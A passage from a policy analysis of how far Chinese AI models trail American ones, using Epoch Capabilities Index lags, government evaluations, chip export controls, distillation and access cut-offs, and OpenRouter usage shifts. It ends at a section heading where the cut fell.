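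Developers of open models could estimate this at a much smaller scale. They could train three copies of the same base model, one on answers from a closed American model, one on answers from the best Chinese open-weight model, and one on the base model's own filtered answers, then run the same reinforcement learning on all three. If the three then performed about equally well, the source of the answers would matter little by the end of training, and blocking access to American outputs would mainly make the start of training slower and more expensive for a rival. If the copy trained on American answers still performed much better, CNAS's case would be much stronger.

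## The measured gap between American and Chinese models, and the part played by chips

Outsiders can measure the gap by testing a Chinese company's finished models and looking up when American models first scored as well, but they can't retrain the Chinese models to see how they would have done without American help. From late 2024 to the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models usually trailed American ones by four to nine months. The gap has probably widened since, mainly because American models improved unusually fast.

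### How to compute a lag

Computing a lag requires a common scale and release dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides the scale. It uses item response theory, a technique from school testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI treats models as students and benchmarks as exams, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best predict all the scores it has collected. A model can therefore get an ECI score without taking every test. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

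Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.33. No American model had exactly that score. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.22 on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.55 on 5 March. This leaves several ways to date the moment when the frontier stood at K3's level:

- Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record K3 beat, the lag is 161 days, or 5.3 months.
- Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first record K3 missed, it is 133 days, or 4.4 months.
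- If the frontier rose steadily between those dates, it passed 157.33 around 18 February, which gives 4.9 months.
- Epoch AI's trend line through all the recent records, which rises by 14 points a year, passed 157.33 around 10 February, which gives 5.1 months.

The choice of method affects the estimated lag less than the error in the score does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On the trend line, the lower score corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the higher score to about three.

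The measured lag also depends on the date. It grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, 7.7 months behind. The next day K3 cut the lag to 4.9 months, and by 1 September it was back up to 6.4. Commentators tend to measure the gap when a new Chinese model appears, which is when it is smallest.

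### Looking forward instead of back

A lag of this kind measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Another measure is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if both sides advance at the same steady pace. Suppose the gap is 6 points. A leader gaining 14 points a year was at the follower's level about five months ago, but a follower gaining 10 points a year needs about seven months to reach the leader's current level.

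For older models, one can count how long each American record stood before a Chinese model equalled it. The table shows this time for some of the records in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| American record | Date | First Chinese model to equal it | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 months |
| o1-mini (136.6) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
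| o3 (147.1) | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | | At least 6 months |

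American companies set ten records between September 2024 and February 2026, and Chinese companies had equalled all of them by July 2026. The lag averaged 6.5 months for both the first five records and the last five, so there is no sign that it grew or shrank. Epoch AI's own average since 2023 is similar, at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. It used an earlier edition of the scores, which may be why its maximum is below the 18 months that Chinese companies took to equal GPT-4.

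The forecast gap is longer for newer models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would score 161. If the Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would reach that level in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. If the steeper trend of either Moonshot or Z.ai continues, the gap would be a little under nine months. Forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027.

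### What can distort the figure

**Unreleased models.** Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories hold theirs back for longer, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety.

American restrictions can therefore make China look closer than it is. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the general release came about two weeks after the first customers got the model. Anyone who measures the gap from general releases would find China about two weeks closer, although no Chinese model had improved.

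**Tuning to benchmarks.** A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble popular tests, a practice some users call "benchmaxxing". This raises the model's scores more than its usefulness. Private tests help detect it, because a developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen.

The gap between American and Chinese models varies widely by field. A model can match the frontier in web design and be a year behind in hacking, so the average gap depends on how much weight each field gets.

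**A changing scale.** Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores as new results come in. It once put the difference between o3 and GPT-5 at about 7 points, but in the September 2026 data the difference is 3. Comparing scores from different editions can therefore create or hide a gap of several points.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two estimates of the lag probably differ because they depend on when one model counts as having matched another.

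ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the performance gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Such percentages are a poor guide to how many months Chinese models trail American ones. K3's ECI score was also 3% below that of Claude Fable 5, the best American model when K3 came out, yet K3 was about five months behind the frontier. That 3% depends on Epoch AI's scale, and would be 8% if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150.

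### The US government's measurements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, began evaluating Chinese models in 2025. It first reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In its next evaluation, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

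CAISI put a number on the lag in May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The calculation is a simpler version of Epoch AI's. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales capability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

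| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were about two months old. The measured lag is therefore two months or eight, depending on the choice of tests. V4 Pro did worst on the two tests whose questions were at least partly secret and on the hacking test, which CAISI built. This pattern could mean that DeepSeek tuned the model to public benchmarks, or that it cares more about mathematics than about hacking.

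CAISI's method has weaknesses. It gives each field equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning are each covered by only one of the nine tests, so V4 Pro's poor results on those two tests make up about two fifths of its total. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. Outsiders can't check PortBench, and the department that runs CAISI also runs the export controls. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them afterwards to make V4 Pro look bad, but the selection could still happen to favour the strengths of American models.

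Epoch AI's scores nevertheless support the figure for V4 Pro. They place it just below GPT-5, which came out 8.5 months earlier. The bigger problem is that V4 Pro was not China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored about two points higher on Epoch AI's scale and was only five to six months behind the frontier. CAISI claimed only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

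### How close Kimi K3 came

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. According to Gordon (2026), Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or very long texts.

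Moonshot was more modest about K3 in use, and admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

Outside estimates of the lag range from about one to six months. K3 ranked third on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and scaling01 converted its result into a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using trend lines. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. On the ECI, scaling01 found a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months when comparing neighbouring models and 6.1 months when comparing trend lines. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. The ECI figures deserve the most weight because they draw on the widest range of tests.

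The newest government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. The American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published it in July. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

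The other test asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none. This is evidence against June reports that Chinese systems had caught up in cybersecurity. However, the evaluators disabled the American models' safeguards, so the public would have got less help from those models than the results suggest. The evaluators also ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they did not estimate an overall lag.

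### Where the two sides stood in December 2026

Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best Chinese score in the September data was K3's 157.33. If no later Chinese model has beaten that score, China was about 17 points and 9.5 months behind at the start of December. Ahmed (2026) similarly wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

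Both of those December figures could be too high. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and other Chinese models that came out after August may also have beaten K3. A new edition of the index could move the scores by a few points.

The American lead grew much faster in points than in time. When K3 appeared, it was 5 points below Fable 5. By November the gap with the best American model had more than tripled in points but only doubled in time, because the frontier rose by 11.5 points in five months, about twice its usual pace. A Chinese company improving at the average rate since early 2025 would need until the second half of 2027 to reach 174. That average is uncertain, because it is 16 points a year measured from DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, but 12 measured from the much better R1, released 25 days later.

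US policy does not explain most of this change. The new US rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, ten days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### The chip controls and the size of the shortage

In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese buyers, BIS restricted those a year later, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, let them resume that August, and in early 2026 began to consider applications to sell the stronger H200.

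By then Beijing was also discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H200, apparently to protect demand for domestic chips. Part of the shortage is therefore China's own choice. Huawei can't yet fill the gap, because its output is projected to be only 4% of Nvidia's.

Smugglers bring some American chips into China, but Chinese developers also rent them abroad, which is easier and was legal for years. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for the development of K3. Under the November rule, which is aimed at such rentals, anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if that centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

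That threshold is low for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that the final training of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's main model before K3, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 750 H100s would need about three months to perform these at full speed, and real clusters run well below that. Moonshot would also need chips for experiments, larger models and its customers.

The rule had effects within days. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the rental price in late November, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 of these chips for a year, roughly seven times the threshold.

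The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. If K4 were no better than it would have been in January, Moonshot's lag behind American models would grow by about six months. China's lag would grow by less if Alibaba, DeepSeek or another company overtook Moonshot in the meantime. The forecast comes from anonymous insiders. Existing suppliers had 90 days to apply for licences, so the full effect will not be visible before 2027.

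Chinese executives complained about chips long before this rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute. K3 was so popular that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers.

### Whether the controls kept China behind

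A compute shortage could explain the whole lag. A leading developer's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, so a rival with a tenth as much would trail by about ten months if everything else were equal. Anthropic spent about ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined in 2025. GPT-5's final training took about eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's, on Epoch AI's rough estimates, and K2.5 scored just below GPT-5 half a year later.

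The usual wait of 6.5 months is shorter than ten months, so Chinese developers have done better than their compute alone would predict. Distillation, published research and good engineering may be part of the reason. Lambert adds that Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training. K3's popularity may have ended that advantage.

But American controls caused only part of the shortage. Lambert notes that Chinese laboratories have raised far less capital than American ones, and a company with a tenth of the money would buy fewer chips even without the controls. At the same growth rate, halving a developer's compute adds about three months to its lag, so the controls would have had to cut Chinese compute to about a quarter to account for all 6.5 months. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would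 have bought if there had been no controls.

Critics point out that four years of controls have not pushed China further behind. Chinese models took 18 months to match GPT-4, and since late 2024 they have taken at most about nine months to match a new record. The early improvement is weak evidence about the controls, though, because most Chinese companies had only begun to build large language models seriously when GPT-4 came out. The later stability of the gap is more relevant, but it could also mean the controls kept China from catching up.

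The critics also argue that the scarcity of chips has made Chinese engineers more efficient. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, released a year earlier. That gain is not unusual, since Gundlach and colleagues assume that algorithms in general become 2.8 times as efficient every year. K3's new way of handling long texts also builds on academic research from 2024, and Lambert notes that American developers have adopted related designs. Scarcity may have encouraged such work in China, but developers with plenty of chips do it too.

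K3 is better evidence for the controls than against them. Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips abroad, and losing them could delay K4 by half a year, so Chinese engineers have not learned to do without American chips. The controls have probably added to the lag, perhaps by several months, and would have added more if they had covered rented chips from the start. They may also have side benefits for the country that imposes them. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell by 7% in under a month. If the lost Chinese demand caused that fall, the rule made compute slightly cheaper for American developers.

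### Separating model access from everything else

Access to American models changed at the same time as access to chips. In 2025 and early 2026, Chinese companies could buy more American chips than before. They also rented American chips abroad and collected millions of answers from Claude. China's AI industry was growing too, with more experienced engineers and, as Lambert describes, the beginnings of a market in training data. Any of these could have kept the lag from growing.

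The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how, in November 2026, the US government and American AI companies both clamped down on methods Chinese developers had long used to get chips and distil American models. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and one insider blamed this partly on better defences against distillation. The same person expected the chip rule to delay the model further, into 2027. Moonshot is looking for substitutes, and has rented more chips in Europe and begun to distil models from Google and Meta, 陳 reports. If its K4 model is late, it won't be possible to tell from the date alone whether the chip limits or the distillation defences caused the delay.

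Comparing companies would separate the effects of model access and chips better than comparing countries. If model access matters most, the developers that depended most on Claude should have the longest delays, including those that train on chips in China. If chips matter most, the longest delays should be among developers that rented chips abroad, whether or not they distilled. However, China has only about half a dozen leading developers, and Moonshot belongs to both groups.

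Chance variation makes a small effect hard to detect. The time Chinese companies took to match each of the ten American records typically differed from the average by almost two months. If a restriction on model access added three months to the lag and nothing else changed, researchers could detect the effect with about five new records from before the restriction and five from after it. If the restriction added one month, they would need nearly 50 from each period, and American companies have been setting about seven records a year.

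## What happened when access was cut off

Several earlier cut-offs restricted access to models alone, without the chip limits that complicate the events of November 2026. When a cut-off removes access for one group but not another, economists call it a natural experiment, because researchers can compare the two groups even though nobody designed the experiment.

| Cut-off | Who lost access | How long | What they could still use |
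|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | Everyone in Italy | Four weeks | Workarounds and a few weaker chatbots |
| OpenAI's API block, July 2024 | Developers in mainland China and Hong Kong | Still in force | OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and Chinese models |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | Companies more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate | Still in force | OpenAI's and Google's models through units abroad, and Chinese models |
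| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customers | Under three weeks | Every other model, including Anthropic's older ones |

Some access continued during the long-lasting blocks, and the one block that fully stopped access was short. These cases are therefore better evidence of how users and competitors react to a cut-off than of how much a complete one would slow China.

### Two studies of early ChatGPT bans

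On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose in Italy.

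ChatGPT was only four months old, so few programmers can have depended on it for half their output. Some of the drop may have come from time they spent trying to regain access. In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban briefly raised the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' work, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The two versions reached different results from the same ban and the same website, so a few days of output are evidently a noisy measure of a model's value.

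In *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied scientists' use of ChatGPT, including in countries that never had official access, such as China and Russia. They trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was higher where it was not legally available than where it was. The difference appeared before any major Chinese chatbot was legally available to the public, so Chinese substitutes can't explain it.

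The study shows that the block failed to keep scientists out, but not that it had no effect. Scientists who write in a second language gain more from a program that polishes English, so they might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. Polishing an abstract takes one query, whereas distillation takes millions, so a company could in principle stop distillation without stopping the polishing.

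### Companies that turn away Chinese customers

OpenAI never officially offered its models in China. But according to Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, developers there could often use the API even while the ChatGPT website was blocked. In late June 2024 OpenAI warned these developers by email that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions, and the block took effect on 9 July.

Chinese companies made offers to the displaced customers almost at once. Baidu promised free tokens equal to a customer's past OpenAI usage, while Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered 150 million, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Zhipu told developers that its model "fully benchmarks against OpenAI's product ecosystem" (Daily Sabah, 2024).

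It is much less clear how many customers accepted. Lu heard little from them, and found developers on social media unconvinced that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away. She reasoned that people who had put up with unstable connections and paid intermediaries must have thought OpenAI's models were considerably better. Jiang reported in *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* that some developers were still getting through on the first full day of the block.

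Larger customers could keep using OpenAI's models without a workaround because Microsoft's cloud service sold them in China through a joint venture. Microsoft published a guide to moving to that service on the day many developers learned of the block. Some customers reported using the models there to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms. Lu attributes the companies' different approaches to incentives, since Microsoft's Chinese business had sales targets and OpenAI had none in China.

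In Chinese state media, Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) reported that developers expected no significant impact on the industry, but its headline said the cut would push them to "catch up vigorously". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a block that barely affects developers gives them little reason to work harder.

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 went further by restricting access according to ownership instead of location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule excludes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic feared that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that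 the companies would use Claude to improve competing models.

Zhipu responded to the block within hours with a kit for switching from Claude to its GLM-4.5, including 20 million free tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Anthropic expected to lose revenue, but the loss can't have damaged its research budget much, because it has since raised another $65 billion from investors.

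The rule changed what some companies openly sold. Trae, a coding app backed by ByteDance, dropped Claude in November 2025. It said it would maintain performance with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025). OpenAI and Google are American, so Trae could replace one American model with another.

The competitors, OpenAI and Google, were still selling advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in July 2026. Both companies confirmed the sales, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. No US rule prohibited these sales through Singapore, even though the US government had barred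 British and Canadian programmers from using Fable a month earlier.

Chinese companies also kept using Claude itself. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* cites reports that staff at ByteDance and Ant, a Chinese financial company, still had access to Anthropic's coding tool. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool after reports that it contained hidden code for identifying users in China. An Anthropic employee said the hidden code was a March experiment to stop account abuse and distillation, and that the company had since replaced it with stronger safeguards. Distrust among Chinese companies may therefore have cut off some users who still had access despite Anthropic's rule.

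Neither OpenAI's block nor Anthropic's rule had a visible effect on the capability gap. A Chinese model first equalled GPT-4 two months after OpenAI's block. After Anthropic's rule, Chinese companies took no longer to match the next few American records than they had taken to match the previous few. But Anthropic says these companies kept collecting Claude's answers by the million, so the dates only show how they progressed under a ban that largely failed to cut off their access.

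### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of June 2026 did cut everyone off, and Fable did not return until 1 July.

The cutoff was still a poor test of whether restricting access slows China's AI progress. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, and Fable had been on sale for only three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so anyone with access to Claude could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before. Any Chinese laboratory secretly distilling Claude lost access to the newest version for less than three weeks.

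Competitors were the first to react when Washington removed the model. Z.ai announced the open release of GLM-5.2 and wrote that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" (Gordon, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, 2026). Its shares rose by as much as 48% on Monday 15 June and closed up about 33%, after JPMorgan and Bank of America bet that Chinese models would gain from the order (The Next Web, *Zhipu shares jump*, 2026).

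Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat three announcements as responses to the order: GLM-5.2, Fugu Ultra from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Alibaba's Qwen. "None of this was coincidence," they write, but a Sakana spokesperson called the timing "entirely coincidental" (The Next Web, 2026).

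Both can be partly right. Training a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day, so Z.ai must have built it before the order. The order affected the sales pitch. Sakana AI advertises *Sakana Fugu* as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but the product works by passing parts of a task to other companies' models. If Washington withdrew several American models at once, Fugu could use only the models that remained. It protects a customer against losing one supplier, which is useful but less than the slogan suggests.

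The most capable replacement still available for Fable 5 was another American model, Opus 4.8, rather than GLM-5.2. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Fable scored 1,587, Opus 1,356 and GLM 1,266, according to Tom's Hardware. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale a 90-point difference means that Opus would win about 63% of direct comparisons with GLM. People still had a good reason to download GLM if they wanted a nearly as capable model that nobody could switch off.

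The chip controls then constrained Z.ai. Liu and Osawa report in *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that demand for GLM was growing so fast that the company was short of computing power, and that it was considering designing its own chip. Moonshot also ran short in July and stopped accepting new subscribers for Kimi K3. The chip controls thus limited how much Chinese companies could earn from the restriction on models. They limited the spread of Chinese models less, because anyone with spare chips can host published weights.

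Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that Z.ai gained anything lasting. A month after the jump, its shares fell 35% between 15 and 17 July, when Moonshot released K3. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, warns that other news was moving markets in those days. Still, because Z.ai sells little besides its models, competition from another Chinese laboratory seems likely to hurt it more than a short American ban helped it.

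### Did the withdrawal drive users to Chinese models?

The usual evidence that the restrictions increased use of Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, an American service that lets customers switch between more than 400 models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than American models.

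But the rise began months earlier. At the start of 2026, Chinese models processed less than half as many tokens on OpenRouter as American models, but after February they overtook the American models several times. In the week of the order, the four most-used models were already Chinese. Taboga estimates weekly use on OpenRouter over a longer period. In the table, "leading American models" means the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

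| Week beginning | Leading American models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The American share barely changed in 2025, the year DeepSeek-R1 was released and Anthropic introduced its ownership rule. It fell sharply in the first seven months of 2026, while use of all other models grew by an average of about 58% a month. At that rate, weekly use of Chinese models would have risen in June from at most 12.5 trillion tokens to about 20 trillion. Actual use reached 25 trillion, so at least a fifth of it at the end of the month was growth beyond the trend.

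Even that extra fifth has several possible causes besides the order. Z.ai released its best model in the same month, and companies were complaining about their AI bills. Sobhan reported that the US government also had OpenAI limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the end of June, so customers were waiting for a second American model. Fable had only just gone on sale, so few companies can have built products on it that they then had to move. If the order had a large effect, it must have been mainly because companies feared further withdrawals.

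If customers had left only because Fable was unavailable, the American share should have recovered in July, after Fable returned. Instead, use of other models apparently kept growing. A lasting loss of trust could explain this, but low prices could explain it equally well, and K3's release in the middle of the month may also have contributed.

Companies that switch to Chinese models tend to cite price. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi, and its chief executive wrote on 27 June that this and other steps had "cut our AI spend nearly in half". The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 on Fable 5.

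Prices per token exaggerate the saving, because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer. The total cost of running the same tests is a fairer comparison. The testing company Artificial Analysis paid $712 to run its whole set of tests on GLM-5.2, $2,437 on Kimi K3, $3,753 on Opus 4.8 and $5,631 on Fable 5. GLM still cost less than a fifth as much as Opus. A saving that large would attract customers even if Washington had never withdrawn a model.

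A newer study, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looks for the same kind of reaction inside China. It counts "forks", the copies that programmers make of a public software project to change it. Around major American policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 per week for American projects. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

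Interest in language models may have risen faster in China at those times anyway. ChatGPT, for example, appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls and set off a rush into language models among Chinese companies. Copying a project is also better evidence of interest than of progress. The study makes it plausible that restrictions push Chinese programmers towards open models, but its design can't establish that they do.

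The withdrawal probably sped up a shift that price had already started. Its effect apart from price may have been anything from negligible to a few trillion tokens a week, and nobody has published the daily figures for comparable customers needed to determine it.

### How widely Chinese open-weight models have spread

OpenRouter is a poor sample of the world's AI use. Its eight million users are mostly engineers who chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models. Most people and companies buy AI as a subscription to a chatbot, a coding tool or an office system, and their use never passes through OpenRouter. The service also has customers in many countries, so its totals can't show how much American companies rely on Chinese models, despite KrASIA's headline.

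Published usage shares also depend on which models are counted. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026, but the 61% figure covers only the most popular models.

Shares of tokens differ greatly from shares of revenue. A study of OpenRouter in mid-2025, which Taboga cites, put the average price at $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, the leading American models' 13 trillion tokens in the week of 20 July would have cost customers about $25 million, and the other models' 45 trillion about $10 million. The American companies would have had 23% of the tokens but roughly 70% of the revenue. This is only a rough guide, because prices have changed since 2025 and K3 is not cheap. But revenue pays for the next model. American companies' use on OpenRouter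 also nearly tripled in the same half-year in which their share of tokens fell sharply.

Chinese models are more widely used among developers who build on open weights. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to the ATOM Report, which is cited in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The June order came after this rise, so it can't have caused it, and blocks on Chinese customers could not have had much influence on developers elsewhere. The figure compares Qwen only with other downloadable models, so it reflects the weakness of American open models and provides little evidence about Claude or GPT.

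Some governments have made the same choice. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen. Both decisions date from 2025, before Washington had withdrawn any access.

American companies use Chinese models to train their own as well. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained the base of its Inkling model itself but began the fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers this way. American rules against distillation are meant to hold back Chinese competitors, but they also leave smaller American developers to learn from Chinese models.

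Patents understate American companies' interest in Chinese models. American patents often mention Claude, ChatGPT and Llama but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* suggests that companies' lawyers prefer not to mention those models in patents.

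In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because these were cheap, easy to customise and good, according to The Record. The chairs did not list loss of access to American models among the companies' reasons. They called the use of Chinese models a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

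### What the June order cost the United States and its partners

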